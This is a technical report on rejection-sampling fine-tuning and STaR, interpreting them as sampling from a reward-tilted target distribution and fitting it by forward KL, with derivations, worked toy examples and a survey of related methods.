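# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and STaR as approximate sampling from a reward-tilted distribution

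## What are rejection-sampling fine-tuning, STaR and a reward-tilted distribution?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improves a language model using its own output. A developer draws many responses from the model, scores each one, discards those that score badly and trains the model on the rest. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) applies this idea to questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning, and the developer keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer. Both methods can be interpreted as sampling from a reward-tilted distribution, which starts from the model's own probabilities and raises those of high-reward responses at the expense of the others. In this interpretation, the filter draws samples from the distribution and the training step fits the model to it.

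### Models, likelihood and reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. It writes in small units called tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Sampling a response means drawing from this distribution, so two draws for the same prompt usually differ. The base model, π0, is the model before the training in question. The learner, π_θ, is the model whose parameters θ the training changes, and it normally starts as a copy of the base model.

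Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning adjusts θ to make the responses in a set of prompt-response pairs more probable, by minimising the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the set. Developers use the same loss to train on human-written answers. It trains the model towards every response in the set, good or bad, so any quality control has to happen before training starts.

The reward, r(x,y), is a number that scores a response y to a prompt x. For mathematics and code, the reward is often a verifier, which gives 1 if the final answer matches or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Open-ended requests usually have no correct answer to check against, so developers instead train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. Its scores can be any real number.

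### Sample, filter, train

With these pieces the loop is short.

1. For each prompt, draw several candidate responses from a proposal distribution, q. Often q is the base model, but it can be a fine-tuned version of it or another model altogether.
2. Score every candidate with the reward.
3. Keep the candidates that score well enough. With a verifier, these are the ones with reward 1.
4. Fine-tune the learner on the kept responses by maximum likelihood.

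The developer can stop there or repeat the process with the new model as the proposal. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that the name "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics. When a distribution is hard to sample directly, statisticians sample from an easier one and accept or reject each draw.

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran the loop once on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. (They abbreviate the method to RFT, which now also stands for reinforcement fine-tuning, a different method.) They first fine-tuned LLaMA models, Meta's open models, on the human-written solutions. They then drew 100 solutions per training question from each fine-tuned model, discarded those with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation,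 and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They added these to the human solutions and trained the original pre-trained model on both. Accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

A high acceptance rate alone does not make a useful training set. The 33-billion-parameter model produced more correct solutions than any of the smaller ones, 88.7 in every 100, yet it gained nothing (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Its correct solutions varied little, with 2.78 distinct equation lists per question against 5.25 for the 7-billion model, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the training questions. Pooling the filtered solutions of several models raised the 7-billion model's accuracy further, to 49.3%.

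Yuan and colleagues removed near-duplicate solutions, so the kept set no longer reflects how likely the model was to write each solution. A solution that the model writes in forty out of a hundred tries counts the same in training as one that it writes once.

### STaR

A year earlier, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) published a loop of the same kind for reasoning in *STaR*. They use "rationale" to mean the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Their method needs a pre-trained model, a large set of questions with answers but no reasoning, and a few worked examples (ten, say) in the prompt to show the model what a rationale looks like. One round of their Algorithm 1 runs as follows.

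1. The current model writes one rationale and one answer for each question. It decodes greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, so there is a single attempt per question and no random sampling.
2. If the answer is right, the question, rationale and answer go into the training set.
3. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in view, and a successful second attempt goes into the training set with the hint deleted.
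4. The developer returns to the original pre-trained model and fine-tunes it on the whole training set.
5. The resulting model becomes the current model for the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Step 4 goes back to the original model to guard against overfitting. The loop doesn't check the rationale itself. Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales leading to right answers are better on average than the others, which is plausible for long addition but less so for five-option multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess is right a fifth of the time. They also describe the loop as approximating a reinforcement-learning gradient.

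Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday matters, it reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. The difference is about six of the 1,221 test questions, well within chance, and the 72.5% is the best result of a run that they continued until it levelled off. The improvement over GPT-J itself is stronger evidence than this well-known near-tie. GPT-J reached 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, while STaR reached 68.8% even without the hinted second attempts.

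On addition of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, even though GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right with only worked examples in its prompt. A model trained on 10,000 sums without rationales reached 76.3%. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, failed to improve on the same task, since filtering can only keep what the model produces. On GSM8K, both methods scored low, with 10.7% for STaR and 5.8% for direct fine-tuning.

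### The neighbouring names

Several methods differ from rejection-sampling fine-tuning and STaR mainly in where the candidates come from and which ones they keep. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) name their method ReST-EM after expectation-maximisation, a classical statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) rank responses with a reward model. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) studies training on best-of-n samples, each of which is the highest-reward response out of n drawn. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses "rejection fine-tuning" for a version in which a stronger teacher model does the sampling.

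| Method | Described by | Candidates | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Zelikman and colleagues | One greedy attempt per question from the current model, plus a hinted attempt after a failure | Attempts with the right answer |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Yuan and colleagues | Up to 100 random samples per question from a model already fine-tuned on the task | Correct solutions, one per distinct list of equations |
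| Rejection fine-tuning with a teacher | *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* | Several samples per question from a model such as GPT-4 | Responses with the right answer |
| ReST-EM | Singh and colleagues | Many random samples per problem from the current model | Every sample with reward 1 |
| RAFT | Dong and colleagues | K random samples per prompt from the current model | The highest-scoring sample for each prompt |
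| Best-of-n fine-tuning | *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* | n random samples per prompt from the base model | The highest-scoring sample for each prompt |

Only the first four rows use a pass mark. RAFT and best-of-n fine-tuning rank the candidates for each prompt and keep the best, even when all of them are poor. Ranking across all prompts at once can instead leave some prompts with no responses. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, the five best responses overall include two for one prompt and none for another, whose best response scored only 0.6. The choice of filter therefore also determines which prompts the learner trains on.

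ReST-EM and STaR restart each round of training from the base model, while RAFT continues from the current model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes a use of best-of-n in training that falls outside this family. The developer still draws n responses when the model is in use, and trains the model to do well when the best of them is selected.

### Present-day use

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods of preference fine-tuning. Developers can apply it after instruction tuning (the first round of training on example answers), after reinforcement learning, or after reinforcement learning with a verifier as the reward. His examples are older systems, including OpenAI's WebGPT, an early Anthropic assistant and Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

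In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) call reinforcement learning the de facto standard for reasoning tasks. Filtering can still produce training data for other stages. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) propose training a model on written-out searches for a solution and then applying reinforcement learning, and they suggest a STaR-like filter as one way to produce the searches. This fits Lambert's account of filtering as a method that can go almost anywhere in a pipeline.

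It is harder to judge how much filtering contributes to any particular model, because Lambert says the choices of prompts, reward model and where filtering happens in the pipeline are mostly unpublished. His teaching code includes a sensible control, which trains a second model on randomly chosen responses. If the model trained on filtered responses does not outperform this control, the reward has added nothing.

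### The reward-tilted distribution

Suppose the developer wants a model that favours high-reward responses but otherwise stays like the base model. The reward-tilted distribution makes this exact:

p(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The reward changes the base model's distribution a lot when the tilt temperature, β, is small, and very little when β is large. This is different from the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The normalising constant, Z(x), is the sum of the numerator over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to 1.

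For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses. A and B are correct solutions that use different methods, C is wrong, and a verifier assigns the reward.

| Response | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.585 | 0.786 | 0.80 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.196 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0 |

As β shrinks, the wrong response loses its probability to the correct ones. But A stays four times as probable as B all the way along, because both have the same reward and the tilt multiplies them by the same factor. In the limit what remains is the base model restricted to accepted responses:

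p(y|x) = π0(y|x) · r(x,y) / Z(x), where Z(x) is now the total probability of the accepted responses.

Here Z(x) is 0.5. It is the acceptance rate, the share of the base model's responses that pass the verifier, and it has to be above zero for the limit to exist. Kruszewski and colleagues prove the convergence and give the gap at any β. The total variation distance between the tilted distribution and its limit (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is

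e^(−1/β)(1 − Z) / (Z + e^(−1/β)(1 − Z)).

At β = 0.25 in the example, this comes to 0.018, which is the probability still left on C. They also point out that the limit is a natural target because, of all distributions that give only accepted responses, it is the closest to the base model, as measured by the KL divergence from that distribution to the base model.

With graded rewards, however, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward response as β goes to 0, or on several if they tie, and the probability of correct responses that score slightly lower goes to 0. Best-of-n samples from a distribution that is close to the tilted one but not identical to it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature to the selection step and proves that the resulting samples approach the tilted distribution, with a KL divergence that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

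### Two ways to measure the distance to the target

The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical, and it depends on the order in which one takes them. With p as the target and π_θ as the learner, the two orders are

forward KL: KL(p || π_θ) = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / π_θ(y|x)]

reverse KL: KL(π_θ || p) = Σ π_θ(y|x) log [π_θ(y|x) / p(y|x)]

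where both sums run over all responses. Forward KL is an average over the target, so it becomes large when the learner misses responses that the target contains. Reverse KL is an average over the learner, and it becomes large when the learner produces responses that the target makes rare.

The example shows how much the order can matter when comparing two imperfect learners with the target at β = 0.25. The narrow learner gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.980, 0.002 and 0.018, so it almost never uses the second route. The wide one gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20, which keeps both routes in proportion but makes it wrong a fifth of the time.

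| Learner | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Wide | 0.16 | 0.32 |

For the same target, forward KL is lower for the wide learner and reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. The difference is greater in the verifier limit, where reverse KL is infinite for any learner that gives C any probability, while forward KL remains finite as long as the learner covers A and B. Developers can also combine the two, as in *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution with a weighted mixture of forward and reverse KL.

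Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses a filter and a likelihood loss, with no explicit divergence. This report examines the claim that the filter and the loss implicitly define a target and a divergence. Under this claim, the target is the base model restricted to accepted responses, which the filter samples from, and maximum likelihood on those samples fits the learner to the target by forward KL.

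## Why does training on filtered samples follow the gradient of a forward KL?

The claim that filtered training fits the learner to its target by forward KL rests on an identity between two gradients, which takes three lines to derive. The derivation also gives a way to measure how far the learner is from its target, and it shows where filtered training and reinforcement learning begin to differ.

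### The derivation

For a single prompt, x can drop out of the notation, and one formula covers the target for graded rewards and for verifiers:

p(y) = π0(y) · w(y) / Z

where w(y) is the unnormalised weight. It equals exp(r(y)/β) for a graded reward and r(y) itself for a verifier, and Z is the average of w over the base model. The target depends on the base model and the reward, and θ appears nowhere in it.

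Splitting the logarithm in the forward KL gives

KL(p || π_θ) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log π_θ(y)

The first sum contains no θ, so only the second contributes to the gradient (written ∇, always with respect to θ):

∇KL(p || π_θ) = −E_p[∇log π_θ(y)]

where E_p is an average over responses drawn from p. This is already the gradient of maximum-likelihood training on samples from the target. The developer has samples from π0 instead, and substituting the definition of p turns the average into one over π0:

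∇KL(p || π_θ) = −(1/Z) · E_π0[w(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

With a verifier, w is 0 or 1. A rejected response contributes nothing, and an accepted one contributes its ordinary maximum-likelihood gradient, which is what filtering and then fine-tuning does. The factor 1/Z comes from how the developer averages. If K of N draws pass, K/N estimates Z, so dividing the summed gradient by K and not by N supplies the 1/Z. (Z differs from prompt to prompt, so pooling the accepted responses of many prompts gives the prompts unequal weights.)

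The identity holds at every θ, however far the learner is from the base model, as long as fresh samples come from the same fixed π0 in π0's proportions. Common practice breaks this condition in small ways. Sampling at a different decoding temperature changes the proposal distribution, and removing near-duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did, changes the proportions among the correct solutions.

For graded rewards, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, propose training on base-model samples with each log-likelihood multiplied by exp(r/β)/Z, and show that this is maximum likelihood on the tilted distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues derive the filtered gradient from a method that samples from the learner and weights each sample by p/π_θ. When they sample from π0 instead, the weight becomes the verifier's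 0 or 1 divided by Z.

The possible combinations are easy to confuse, so it helps to set them side by side.

| Samples come from | Weight on each ∇log π_θ | What the average equals |
|---|---|---|
| The target, p | 1 | Minus the forward-KL gradient |
| The base model, π0 | w/Z | Minus the forward-KL gradient |
| The learner, π_θ | p/π_θ | Minus the forward-KL gradient |
| The learner, π_θ | r | The gradient of expected reward |

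### Four responses, computed both ways

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and the verifier accepts the second and third. The base model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so Z = 0.45. The learner is a softmax with one free parameter (a logit) per response:

π_θ(k) = exp(θ_k) / Σ exp(θ_j)

For this model, the derivative of log π_θ(y) with respect to θ_k is 1 − π_θ(k) if k is the response y, and −π_θ(k) otherwise. Averaging this over y drawn from p and negating gives the k-th entry of the forward-KL gradient, π_θ(k) − p(k). The last column gives this gradient at the start of training, when the learner is still a copy of the base model.

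| Response | Base model | Verifier | Target p | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | +0.500 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.667 | −0.367 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.333 | −0.183 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | +0.050 |

Now the same gradient by way of the filter. Response 2 turns up with probability 0.30, and the gradient of its log-probability is (−0.50, 0.70, −0.15, −0.05). Response 3 turns up with probability 0.15 and has gradient (−0.50, −0.30, 0.85, −0.05). The other two fail and add nothing. Weighting and adding gives

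0.30 · (−0.50, 0.70, −0.15, −0.05) + 0.15 · (−0.50, −0.30, 0.85, −0.05) = (−0.225, 0.165, 0.0825, −0.0225)

and multiplying by −1/0.45 returns (0.500, −0.367, −0.183, 0.050), as in the table.

Training moves against the gradient, so the logits of responses 1 and 4 go down even though neither response was in the training set. Filtered training lowers the probability of wrong answers like these only by raising the probability of accepted responses, since the total has to stay at 1.

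The starting distance is easy to work out. On accepted responses p is π0 divided by Z, so the ratio p/π0 is 1/Z for each of them and

KL(p || π0) = log(1/Z)

which here is 0.80 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A toy example in the appendix of Kruszewski and colleagues agrees. Their base model is right 66% of the time, and they report a forward KL of 0.4155, which is log(1/0.66).

One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves the learner to (0.315, 0.449, 0.187, 0.049). Its accuracy rises from 0.45 to 0.64, and the forward KL falls from 0.80 to 0.46.

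### The first step is also a policy-gradient step

Reinforcement learning aims at the learner's expected reward, J(θ) = E_πθ[r(y)], which for a verifier is its accuracy. The gradient of this quantity, the policy gradient, is

∇J(θ) = E_πθ[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

The expression matches the filtered gradient except that the average runs over the learner instead of the base model. At the start of training the two are the same model, so

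∇J = −Z · ∇KL(p || π_θ) when π_θ = π0

In the four-response example, the policy gradient is (−0.225, 0.165, 0.0825, −0.0225), the intermediate vector in the calculation of the filtered gradient. A developer who takes a single small step on accepted samples is doing policy-gradient reinforcement learning.

Zelikman and colleagues justify STaR this way. They treat the model as sampling a rationale and then an answer, write down the expected number of correct answers, and note that the 0/1 reward in the policy gradient removes every rationale that ends in a wrong answer, as STaR's filter does. The two approximations they name are greedy decoding, which reduces the variance of the gradient but may bias exploration, and taking many gradient steps on one batch of data. They leave a closer study of the link to future work.

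Taking many steps on samples from a fixed model departs from the policy gradient, but minimising a forward KL to a fixed target calls for those steps, so they are not an approximation under the forward-KL derivation. Greedy decoding is a departure under either description. In the example, the base model's most probable response is number 1, which is wrong, so a greedy attempt would leave the prompt with no training data before any hint, although 45% of random samples pass. If response 2 had been the most probable, greedy decoding would have kept it every time and never kept response 3.

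STaR's gradient also matches the policy gradient only in the first round. From the second round on, STaR trains the original model on rationales from a later model, so the learner and the proposal differ even before the first gradient step.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, put both methods into one notation. They split a response into a thinking trace and an answer, and look only at how training changes the distribution of traces. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the gradient of the objective is minus the reference model's accuracy times the gradient of a forward KL, and the target is the reference model's distribution over traces given that the answer comes out right. This target gives each trace weight according to how often it leads to a correct answer. For reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward they obtain the same formula with the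 current learner in the place of the reference model. (Their text describes the first objective as "maximizing" the divergence, but the minus sign in their equation means that training minimises it.)

These objectives have been called "local" forward KLs. In reinforcement learning, the target is the learner's own distribution restricted to correct responses, which is held fixed for one step and then recomputed. Each step reduces a forward KL to a different target, so the sequence of steps need not reduce the forward KL to any fixed distribution.

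Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, had made the same separation for reinforcement learning in general. They divide an update into an improvement, which multiplies the current distribution by the reward and renormalises it, and a projection, which fits the model to the result by forward KL. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, takes one gradient step of the projection and then recomputes the improvement. Completing the projection each time is a different algorithm, which Le Roux had introduced earlier under the name Iterative PoWER. Their formula for the expected reward of the improved distribution is

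J · (1 + Var(r)/J²)

and for a 0/1 reward, whose variance is J(1 − J), it comes to exactly 1. The improved distribution is always right, and what the model gains depends on how much of the projection the developer carries out.

### What separates the two gradients afterwards

Write π̃_θ for the learner restricted to accepted responses and renormalised. Every accepted response then has π_θ(y) = J(θ) · π̃_θ(y), and the forward KL splits into two parts:

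KL(p || π_θ) = −log J(θ) + KL(p || π̃_θ)

The first part measures how often the learner is wrong, and the second how far it has distorted the proportions among correct responses. Kruszewski and colleagues prove a similar decomposition for a wider family of divergences, of which the forward KL is a limiting case.

At the start of training, π̃_θ equals p, so the second part is zero. Zero is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero, and the whole gradient comes from −log J. This is why the filtered loss gradient matches the policy gradient on the first step. After the learner has moved, π̃_θ usually differs slightly from p, and the second part adds a term to the filtered loss gradient that the policy gradient lacks.

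After the single step above, response 2 is 2.40 times as probable as response 3, compared with twice as probable in the base model. Of the forward KL of 0.456, 0.452 comes from the probability on wrong answers and 0.004 from the distorted ratio between responses 2 and 3. The methods therefore differ in their next update, and the table shows the direction in which each moves the logits. The policy gradient is divided by the current accuracy to put the updates on the same scale.

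| Response | Filtered samples from π0 | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.315 | −0.315 |
| 2 | +0.218 | +0.257 |
| 3 | +0.146 | +0.107 |
| 4 | −0.049 | −0.049 |

Filtered training and the policy gradient treat the wrong responses the same way, but they divide the gain between the two correct ones differently, because the policy gradient's target now has the learner's current ratio of 2.40 to 1. Under the policy gradient, each correct response's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the more probable one keeps moving further ahead. With very small steps, the policy gradient in this example reaches 90% accuracy with response 2 at 4.7 times the probability of response 3, and in the limit response 2 ends up with all the probability. Filtered training can also drift away from 2 to 1 on the way, as its first step did, but it stops only at p. These figures are for a model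 with a separate parameter for each response. In a language model all responses share parameters, so the drift could be faster or slower.

The toy example of Kruszewski and colleagues shows the second part in a trained model. The target gives two correct responses equal probability. A model that gives them 0.8 and 0.1 is right 90% of the time, yet its forward KL is 0.57, higher than the 0.42 of the base model before training, which is right 66% of the time. Wrong responses account for 0.11 of the 0.57, and the uneven split between the two correct ones accounts for the other 0.46.

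An importance weight converts the forward-KL gradient into the policy gradient. Multiplying each accepted sample's gradient by π_θ(y)/π0(y) turns an average over π0 into an average over π_θ. Ghosh and colleagues point out that omitting the weight gives a biased estimate of the policy gradient. The same estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the forward KL. They add that the bias need not hurt, because uncorrected updates on samples from the best possible policy would lead directly to that policy, although they concede that this is of no practical use to anyone who doesn't already have it.

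Some work describes the gap as a loose lower bound. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following Qin and Springenberg, writes the expected reward as an importance-weighted average over the reference model's samples and applies the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u to the weights. In the notation used here, the result is

J(θ) ≥ Z · [1 + KL(p || π0) − KL(p || π_θ)]

so lowering the forward KL raises a floor under the accuracy. The floor touches the true accuracy at the start and falls behind later. After one step in the example it is 0.604 against an actual 0.636, and when the learner has reached the target exactly it guarantees only 0.81 to a model that is never wrong. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the remedy of Qin and Springenberg, who put the importance weights back in to tighten the bound, and clips the weights to between 0.2 and 1.8 in its own comparison.

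The looseness comes from the inequality, though, and is little evidence about filtered training. Dropping the second part of the decomposition gives a better lower bound, J(θ) ≥ exp(−KL(p || π_θ)), which is never lower than the other and reaches 1 when π_θ = p. A forward KL of 0.1 nats, for instance, guarantees an accuracy of at least 90%.

### Measuring the distance to the target

A developer cannot tell from the training loss alone how close the learner is to the target. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) writes the fine-tuning loss as the forward KL plus the entropy of the target, which measures how varied the target's responses are and does not change during training. In the four-response example, the entropy is 0.64 nats, so a loss of 0.64 nats means a perfect fit. For real responses, the entropy is unknown, so a loss of 200 nats per response could be excellent or poor.

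Subtracting the base model's log-probabilities removes the unknown. On accepted responses log p(y) = log π0(y) − log Z, and therefore

KL(p || π_θ) = −log Z + E_p[log π0(y) − log π_θ(y)]

A developer can estimate every term on the right.

1. Before training, draw responses from the base model and run the verifier.
2. Record the acceptance rate for each prompt as the estimate of Z.
3. Set aside some of the accepted responses and never train on them.
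4. At each checkpoint, compute the log-probability of every held-out response under both models, summed over its tokens.
5. Average the differences for each prompt, add −log Z, and average over prompts.

The value starts at log(1/Z) and would be zero for a perfect learner. After the first step in the example, the average difference is −0.342, so the value is 0.799 − 0.342 = 0.457, which matches the directly calculated 0.456 up to rounding.

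Some details can distort the estimate. Most fine-tuning software reports a loss averaged over tokens, which would make a long response count for less than its probability implies. If the developer sampled at a changed temperature or cut off improbable tokens, log q has to replace log π0, and the check then measures the distance to the restricted proposal. Prompts with no passing samples drop out, so the average covers only prompts that the base model can sometimes solve. Estimating Z from a few samples also biases −log Z upwards, but this bias cancels when comparing two checkpoints because −log Z is the same in both.

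For each held-out response y, the difference −log Z + log π0(y) − log π_θ(y) is the log of the ratio of the target's probability to the learner's. These individual values are worth keeping along with their average, which can hide a few responses that are far less probable under the learner than under the target.

### When the pool of samples is finite

The identity holds for averages over the base model, but a developer trains on a finite pool, often for several passes. The samples give an unbiased estimate of the gradient at the current θ only on the first pass, because after that θ has already been fitted to them. Over many passes, training minimises the forward KL to the pool's own frequencies instead of to the target p.

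In the four-response example, if four responses pass, the chance that all four are copies of response 2 is (2/3)⁴, or about one in five. Training to convergence on that pool drives the probability of response 3 to zero. The training loss also goes to zero, but the forward KL to the real target goes to infinity. The problem is worse for language models in one way, because long responses almost never repeat, so any pool contains only a tiny part of what the base model could have written. But training on one solution usually makes similar ones more probable too, which reduces the problem and is why the method works at all. The check above detects the point where the loss on the pool keeps falling but the held-out estimate begins to rise.

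Kruszewski and colleagues list two differences between rejection-sampling fine-tuning and sampling from the learner throughout training. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can overfit to its finite pool of samples, though they don't measure this. Sampling from the learner is more efficient, because more of its samples are accepted as it improves. STaR restarts from the original model at every round, but this doesn't reduce overfitting within a round.

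Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) analyse the problem for the same target in *TailSFT*. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning can fit the accidental frequencies of a finite sample and so overwrite the base model's relative probabilities, which the target preserves. They propose to stop training on a response once its probability has risen far enough above its starting value. In the version they analyse, a response drops out of the loss when its probability under the learner reaches a constant c times its base probability.

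The identity suggests setting c = 1/Z. The target multiplies the base probability of every accepted response by 1/Z, so on a single prompt this choice stops each one at its target probability. With the unlucky pool of four copies, response 2 would stop at 0.667, leaving a third of the probability for responses missing from the pool. A fixed probability threshold doesn't do this, because it pushes probable and improbable solutions towards the same probability.

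Malladi and colleagues prove that with the best choice of c their rule covers the target at least as well as ordinary training or any fixed threshold. The guarantee relative to ordinary training is modest, because a large enough c never takes effect and so ordinary training is already one of the options. Finding the best c also requires knowing the target. The stronger part of the theorem is that the rule can do strictly better, and that a fixed threshold can do worse than no threshold.

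They measure coverage as the share of the target's probability that lies on responses the learner underweights by some factor N or more, so lower is better. Both this measure and forward KL summarize the ratio p/π_θ, but forward KL averages its logarithm, so the two can disagree. In a controlled test, they pre-trained a small model to find paths through graphs with eight valid routes each, then fine-tuned it on data that rewarded one route per graph. Ordinary training had the lowest loss and the best single-attempt accuracy, but all three rules that stopped early on well-fitted examples did better on pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight samples is correct.

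The pattern was similar but less uniform with the open language model OLMo-3 7B. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, pass@16 rose from 74.7% to 78.8% while single-attempt accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.4%. On OMEGA-500, a mathematics set, pass@16 barely changed (32.8% and 32.6%). These runs used existing maths and code datasets, so they are only indirect evidence about a model trained on its own accepted samples, but they support keeping the individual log-ratios from the held-out check. Malladi and colleagues note that coverage is normally impossible to measure because nobody knows the probabilities under the distribution that generated the data. For filtered samples from π0, we know those probabilities up to Z, so the share of held-out responses whose log-ratio is at least log N estimates the coverage directly.

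### Where the idea came from

The same identity underlies the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, first to estimate the probabilities of rare events and then for optimisation. The method draws candidates from an adjustable distribution, keeps those above a score threshold, refits the distribution to them by maximum likelihood and repeats. In the rare-event version, the ideal sampling distribution is the original one restricted to the event. This has the same form as the verifier target, with Z as the probability of the rare event, and the fitting step minimises the same forward KL.

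Reward-weighted regression, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced for robot control in 2007, uses a graded weight instead of the cross-entropy method's threshold. The robot tries actions, and a regression fits the new policy to those actions, weighting each by a transformed reward, typically an exponential of the reward. This transformed reward corresponds to the general weight w in the derivation.

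Norouzi and colleagues brought the exponential target to neural sequence models in 2016 with reward-augmented maximum likelihood, which they tested on speech recognition and machine translation. They trained on outputs sampled in proportion to exp(r/τ), where r measured similarity to the reference answer and τ corresponded to β. They also pointed out that this objective and regularised reinforcement learning use opposite directions of the KL divergence. Their target has no base model, so it weights outputs by reward alone and does not favour those a pre-trained model would be likely to write.

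In 2021, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman used the base model to define the target for controlled text generation. As Kruszewski and colleagues recount, the target was the distribution closest to the base model that satisfies the constraints, and they minimised the forward KL to it with distributional policy gradients, an algorithm from earlier work by Parshakova and colleagues. The algorithm samples from the learner and weights each sample by p/π_θ. The developer can keep drawing new samples, and more of them pass as the learner improves, but the developer has to estimate Z and compute a probability ratio for every response. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids both steps because it draws a fixed set of samples from π0, and p/π0 is the same for every response that passes.

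## How must the reward be bounded for filtering to sample the target?

A verifier filter samples its target exactly, because it keeps every correct response and nothing else. With a graded reward, the target multiplies each base probability by a weight, exp(r/β), which can be any positive number. A filter can only keep a response with a probability between 0 and 1, so the developer has to divide the weights by the largest one, and the reward must therefore have a maximum.

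### The rejection-sampling lemma

Suppose that no response to a prompt scores above r_max. Draw y from the base model and keep it with probability

a(y) = exp((r(y) − r_max)/β)

Then the kept responses are independent, exact samples from the reward-tilted distribution p, and the share of draws that survive is Z · exp(−r_max/β).

The proof is short. The exponent is never positive, so a(y) is a valid probability. The chance of drawing a particular y and then keeping it is

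π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−r_max/β) = p(y) · Z · exp(−r_max/β)

Summing the probability of drawing and accepting each response gives the acceptance rate. Since p sums to 1, dividing the probability of drawing and accepting y by the acceptance rate gives p(y).

John von Neumann published rejection sampling in 1951, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates this version as a folklore result. With a 0/1 verifier, r_max is 1, so the rule accepts every correct response and accepts a wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). At β = 0.25, it accepts 1.8% of wrong responses, and as β goes to 0 it becomes the ordinary pass-or-fail filter.

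In a graded example, a prompt's responses score 0, 1 or 2, and β = 0.5. The weights exp(r/β) are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and Z is 2.11. The table shows the results of filtering 1,000 draws, first with the correct ceiling and then with one that is too low.

| Reward | Base model | Kept, r_max = 2 | Resulting share | Kept, r_max = 1 | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 16.5 | 0.43 | 121.8 | 0.55 |
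| 1 | 0.09 | 12.2 | 0.32 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.26 | 10 | 0.05 |

With the correct ceiling, the filter keeps about 39 of the 1,000 responses, so each training example takes about 26 draws. With the ceiling at 1, a reward-2 response would need an acceptance probability of 7.4, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the best responses get only a fifth of the share they should have. The mistake is easy to miss because the yield rises to one response per 4.5 draws.

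The second run samples exactly from a different target, the tilted distribution for the clipped reward min(r, 1). Guessing r_max too low therefore has the same effect as clipping the reward at the guess. Guessing too high causes no error, but raising the guess by β cuts the yield by a factor of e.

Developers rarely know r_max, but they could substitute the highest score in the pool. In this example, a pool of 64 draws has a 53% chance of containing no reward-2 response, in which case the substitute would be too low.

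The number of draws needed per accepted response grows quickly as β shrinks. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate that if the best response scores 1 point above a typical one and β is 0.1, the acceptance rate is about 0.00004. They note that practical implementations fix the number of candidates and the number to accept in advance, so the accepted responses may approximate the target poorly. They propose moving towards the target through a sequence of weaker tilts, each of which needs fewer draws but also a new model to sample from.

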